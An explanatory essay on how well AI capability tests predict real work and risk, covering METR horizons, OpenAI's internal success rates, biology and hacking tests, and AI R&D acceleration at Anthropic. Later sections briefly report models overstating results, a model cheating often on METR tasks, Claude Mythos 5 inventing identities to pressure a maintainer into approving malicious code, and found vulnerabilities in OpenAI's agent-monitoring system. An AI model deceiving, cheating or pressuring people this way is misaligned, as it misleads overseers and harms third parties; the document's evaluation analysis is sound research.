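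Agents can perform much better on precisely specified tasks than on open-ended ones. In a June progress report, METR (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its code. Agents could complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. METR also found agents much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do. Strategic tasks have no equivalent of MirrorCode's original program, which shows exactly what the copy should do.

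METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are getting better at designing evaluations. Their designs were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and those from recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". These verdicts on the designs depend on the taste of METR's staff, but so would METR's decision to use an evaluation.

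Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, set a research problem with a more objective measure of success. Models had to invent a training method that performed as well as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores partly reflect memory.

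In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

One training method and two research questions are a very small sample, but the failures are consistent with the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, whose agents beat published results mostly through standard engineering. Agents seem to do well when they can use a score to check whether a change helped, and much less well when they have to decide what would count as an improvement.

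This may already be changing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers criticized their agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. These are researchers' impressions of their own company's product, but they concern real research rather than a test of it.

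### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Developers have records of what their staff ask agents to do and how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) gives success rates for tasks researchers delegated to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Estimated human time | Success without human help, March 2026 | Success without human help, October 2026 |
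|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far lower than METR's benchmark suggests. METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, is about a working week. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of OpenAI's two October bands gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours.

The writer Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, using OpenAI's data and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so Naam estimated METR horizons from scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with METR horizons of more than six hours.

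If GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about seven hours, close to Naam's estimate. The conversion from index scores is therefore probably a smaller problem than the possible difference between an hour on METR's scale and an hour on OpenAI's. OpenAI explained its method in a report in September and has since updated it.

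| | METR's benchmark | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set with complete instructions | Whatever researchers chose to delegate |
| Human time | Mostly measured, with people new to the task | Estimated |
| Judging success | Mostly automatic scoring | An AI system that classifies sessions |
| Unclear outcomes | Every run gets a score | Left out in the September report |
| Human help | None available | Success counts only without it |

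Some of these differences make the agents look worse in OpenAI's records. A researcher may give an agent a vague request and correct its course later, which would be an efficient way to work but would not count as a success without help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Some requests may also be impossible, for example because the agent lacks access to a file. If 15% of requests were impossible, and the rest followed METR's curve, the 80% horizon in October would be 34 minutes instead of 16. (The 16 minutes come from the same rough fit as the 2.2 hours, and are close to the 12 that Naam's figures imply.)

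METR's task times are also probably longer than OpenAI's staff would need, because METR times people who don't know the project. If a researcher who knew the code needed half as long, METR's horizon would halve. Combined with the allowance for impossible requests, this would shrink a 33-fold gap to about eightfold.

The choice of tasks could have the opposite effect. Researchers have little reason to delegate a job they expect the agent to fail, so the records may contain too many tasks that suit agents. The mix of tasks can greatly change the overall success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. With equal numbers of both, the average would be 52%. If three quarters of the requests were for code, it would be 39%, even though the agents would be no worse at either task.

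Comparing tasks by length can also exaggerate the difference in the ability they require. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks in METR's suite were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. If this is also true of OpenAI's tasks, going from 12 minutes to 30 requires very little extra ability, and the gap that matters is the increase of about 13-fold from 30 minutes to between six and seven hours.

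The two measures therefore differ too much to support a figure like 33. But none of these corrections plausibly removes the whole gap, and OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. A manager who assumed that an agent with a six-hour horizon at 80% success could do any six-hour job unsupervised would be disappointed most of the time.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The figure can't settle the dispute, because an agent can lead a task and still need help that would prevent OpenAI from recording it as a success.

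### Different levels, similar trends

Agents' performance in real work could lag behind their benchmark performance and still improve at the same pace. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach a given horizon in real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's benchmark. ErnestScribbler found the same pattern within METR's data, where errors in the human task times affected the horizons much more than they affected the doubling time.

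OpenAI's figures give this view some support. The odds of success (successes per failure) offer a simple way to compare the two trends. At METR's pace, horizons would double 1.9 times between March and October. Given the slope of GPT-5's curve, this would triple the odds on tasks of any fixed length. In OpenAI's records, the odds grew 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours.

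The data are not reliable enough to give this close match much weight. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so part of the increase could come from people learning which jobs suit an agent. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem because its projects stay the same, and its best score also rose steeply in 2026.

Naam disagrees that the trends match, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The published success rates are also consistent with this, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. In the rough fit, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 133 in October, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. However, the published bands begin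 at two-hour tasks, far longer than either 80% figure, so both figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

One would expect a flatter curve if many of the remaining failures had little to do with task length. Even a better model can't open a file it has no permission to read, or tell which of two experiments a researcher meant. If more than a fifth of all requests fail for such reasons, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon, however long its horizon on METR's benchmark. Companies could raise the success rate by giving agents better access and clearer requests, but a benchmark that supplies both from the start can't measure how much this would help.

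## What capability scores can show about risk

Agents do worse in real work than on benchmarks, so they might also be less dangerous than their scores suggest. Ability is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. An agent that could break into a hospital's network does harm only if it attacks, whether on someone's instructions or unprompted, and the hospital's defences fail.

### From a test score to a harm

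Safety researchers usually start from a threat model, a description of one way harm could happen. For example, a criminal with little technical training might use an AI agent to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The researchers work out which abilities the agent would need, such as finding a flaw in the hospital's software and moving through its network unnoticed. They can't test these on a working hospital, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless substitutes such as breaking into a practice network. The agent's developer also sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

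| Link in the chain | Question in the hospital example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can the agent break into such a network? | Capability tests on proxy tasks |
| Propensity | Will a criminal try this, or the agent do it unprompted? | Crime records, tests of the model's behaviour |
| Access | Can the criminal get hold of the model? | The developer's release decisions and security |
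| Safeguards | Will the model refuse, or the developer notice and cut off the user? | Attempts to break the safeguards |
| Outside defences | Does the hospital fix flaws quickly and keep backups? | Security audits, incident reports |

Capability tests cover only the first row, and the other rows can matter more. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 criminals try to use each of two models to attack a hospital, and a model's test score equals its chance of success. Model X scores 90%, but its developer's safeguards stop 99% of the criminals, so ten get through and nine succeed. Model Y scores 45%, but anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, so all 1,000 can use it and 450 succeed, 50 times as many as with Model X.

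Real models also differ widely in what they will help with. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades the models of nine developers. One test consists of direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, and a model fails if it walks the user through the task. Scores range from 18.8 for Mistral to 97.2 for Google. A model that knows the answers can still score well by refusing.

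### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

If an agent can't break into a practice network with well-known flaws, it almost certainly can't break into a well-defended hospital's network. This argument can rule out a risk as long as the test task is easier than the harmful one and requires the same abilities, and the testers brought out the model's best performance. The conclusion can also become outdated, because a better scaffold may later let the same model do more.

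Passing the proxy task is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. An agent that passes may still fail against a hospital whose staff notice it, and even a capable agent is a threat only if the other conditions for harm are also met.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new models, 20 could carry out the hospital attack. Of those 20, 19 pass the proxy test, as do eight of the other 80. Of the 73 models that fail, only one could carry out the attack, so failing is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. If a bad scaffold caused ten of the 20 capable models to fail instead of one, 82 models would fail, and 12% of them would have the ability.

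As models improve, the proxy task may become easy for nearly all of them. Suppose 72 of the 80 models without the dangerous ability now pass, along with 19 of the 20 that have it. Then 21% of the 91 models that pass have the ability, compared with 20% of all the models, so a pass is almost uninformative. A failure is also less reassuring than before, because one of the nine models that fail has the ability.

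In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. A developer in that position can look for a harder proxy test or treat the model as dangerous. Treating it as dangerous may impose safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, but looking for a harder test takes time, during which the model may already be in use.

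### Virology questions and a laboratory trial

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong. Expert virologists with internet access answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialties correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A person who did that well would almost certainly be good at laboratory work too, because people learn to solve these problems by doing that work. A model can have the knowledge without the practice, so it may not be able to make its user competent in a laboratory.

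*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole sequence of tasks.

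The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

In the trial, models that could outscore experts on written questions did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But the trial can't rule out substantial help. So few participants finished that a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten. The participants were also novices, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one difficult step. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Laboratory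 trials take months to run and analyse, so their results will usually be about models that developers have already replaced.

### Hacking tests that models have outgrown

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because a practice network can closely resemble a real one. But by mid-2026, the public tests had become too easy for the best models. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) relays an Axios report that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did extremely well on the older benchmarks. These consist of narrow puzzles, such as scripted challenges or searches for old flaws left out of a model's training data. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered these tests "useless".

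Slater's firm sells simulated attacks, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks. Even so, the tests no longer seem useful for ruling out a risk. They still can't show that an agent could break into a particular hospital, because a scripted puzzle has a known solution and usually nobody is defending the target.

Testers can also ask agents to look for any unknown flaws in real software. An agent that finds a serious one in a widely used program has demonstrated the dangerous ability directly, so testers don't have to infer it from a proxy. The flaw has to stay secret until the software's developers have fixed it, so outsiders can't immediately check the result. Secrecy is also part of the US government's plans. Constantin reports that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models.

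### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster progress adds to risk indirectly, by leaving less time to test each model and develop safeguards. Models that help build better models could also speed progress up further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting the threshold in the July 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

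Ordinary tests of AI research ability had become less useful for ruling this out. A LessWrong post by wunan relays the complaint that an Anthropic system card, the document published with a new model, described all of its tests of this ability as close to saturation. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. It also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before it could do all the work.

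METR later investigated from inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, which METR did not test itself. The table uses figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) to compare the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

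| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis's objection that such scales have no equal steps matters in practice because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and defensible analyses of the same benchmark scores disagree about whether progress is above or below it.

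METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later improvement look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Bot Mutiny also reports that the benchmarks Anthropic uses are increasingly saturated.

The second condition depends even more on judgment. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026)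 notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't necessarily contradict a doubling of progress. Cotra reasons that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they may have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

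rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, doubling the rate of research takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra thinks the current figure may be nearer ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The calculation shows that the staff's estimate and METR's could both be right, but it depends on a very simple model of research and doesn't confirm either estimate.

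Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", but Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

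On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, relays its explanation that it had based the decision on the general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, and not on observations of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy covers both expected and observed progress. Capability tests alone could not have settled the matter, because testers can't test future models.

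### What European law asks for

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model normally counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Testing matters more once a model is in this group. Under the Act's Code of Practice, developers of these models identify possible harms, assess their likelihood and severity, and take measures against them. They also monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", meaning what the setting where it is used makes possible. The Code therefore covers many more of the steps between a model's abilities and actual harm than a capability threshold does.

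*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether widely used benchmarks supply the evidence that the Code requires. It is the source of the figure of 194,955 questions that Caban cites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with whichever of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities the question tested. No questions covered autonomous AI research, self-replication or evading human oversight. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. More than 100,000 counted as tests of a tendency to invent facts, largely because the study treated a wrong answer to a factual question as an invention.

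The questions came from only six benchmarks, including MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and a set of common-sense questions, which no one would expect to cover self-replication. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests, as well as SecureBio's specialized biology tests, although their own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used the SecureBio tests. The study didn't examine all public benchmarks, so it doesn't support Caban's claim that the missing topics are absent from all of them. METR's RE-Bench, for example, already tested machine-learning research.

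The exact counts are uncertain too. Experts checked the labels on a sample of 597 questions, but if only 48 of the 194,955 questions concern cyberattacks or weapons, the sample probably contained none of them. The check therefore gives little idea of how many such questions Gemini missed. The study also counts 115,700 questions from MMLU, whose actual test has 14,042. The rest appear to be practice material distributed with it. Even so, the study makes a good case that a developer can't meet the Code's requirements by reporting scores on MMLU and similar exams.

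### Thresholds, incidents and inside information

Developers can apply capability thresholds before releasing a model, while they can still prevent harm. A company that commits in advance to a certain response will also find it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. If the test is public, outsiders can check whether the company kept its commitment.

These advantages depend on having a test that still works. A threshold based on a saturated test would apply to every new model or, if developers kept raising it, to none. Cheating can also make the measurement unreliable. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often, ranged from 11 hours to over 270, so whether it met a 40-hour threshold would have depended on how METR counted the cheating.

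A real attack succeeds only if somebody wants to carry it out, has access to the model and gets past both its safeguards and the target's defences, so a successful attack provides evidence about all of these at once. Incidents can also reveal behaviour that no test was looking for. Bot Mutiny reports that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have not found evidence of real-world harm.

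The absence of incidents is weaker evidence, especially for rare disasters. If each use of a model has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of no harm in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million uses without harm, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 cases of serious harm daily. For a harm like an engineered epidemic, waiting for the first case would be too dangerous.

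Monitoring can catch an attempt before it succeeds, but only if the monitor works. In a three-week exercise, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. Attackers can also avoid monitoring by running a downloadable model on their own computers. Testing before release is more important for these models because the developer can't withdraw them later.

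Access to internal data gives outsiders earlier evidence than incidents do, and the Anthropic investigation shows how much it can add. But most readers can't check the result. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. That is a serious concern if the aim is to slow a dangerous race, though the redaction also protects the company's commercial interests.

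Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. With a legal right of access, such investigations would depend less on companies' consent, but the public would still have to trust whoever read the confidential evidence.
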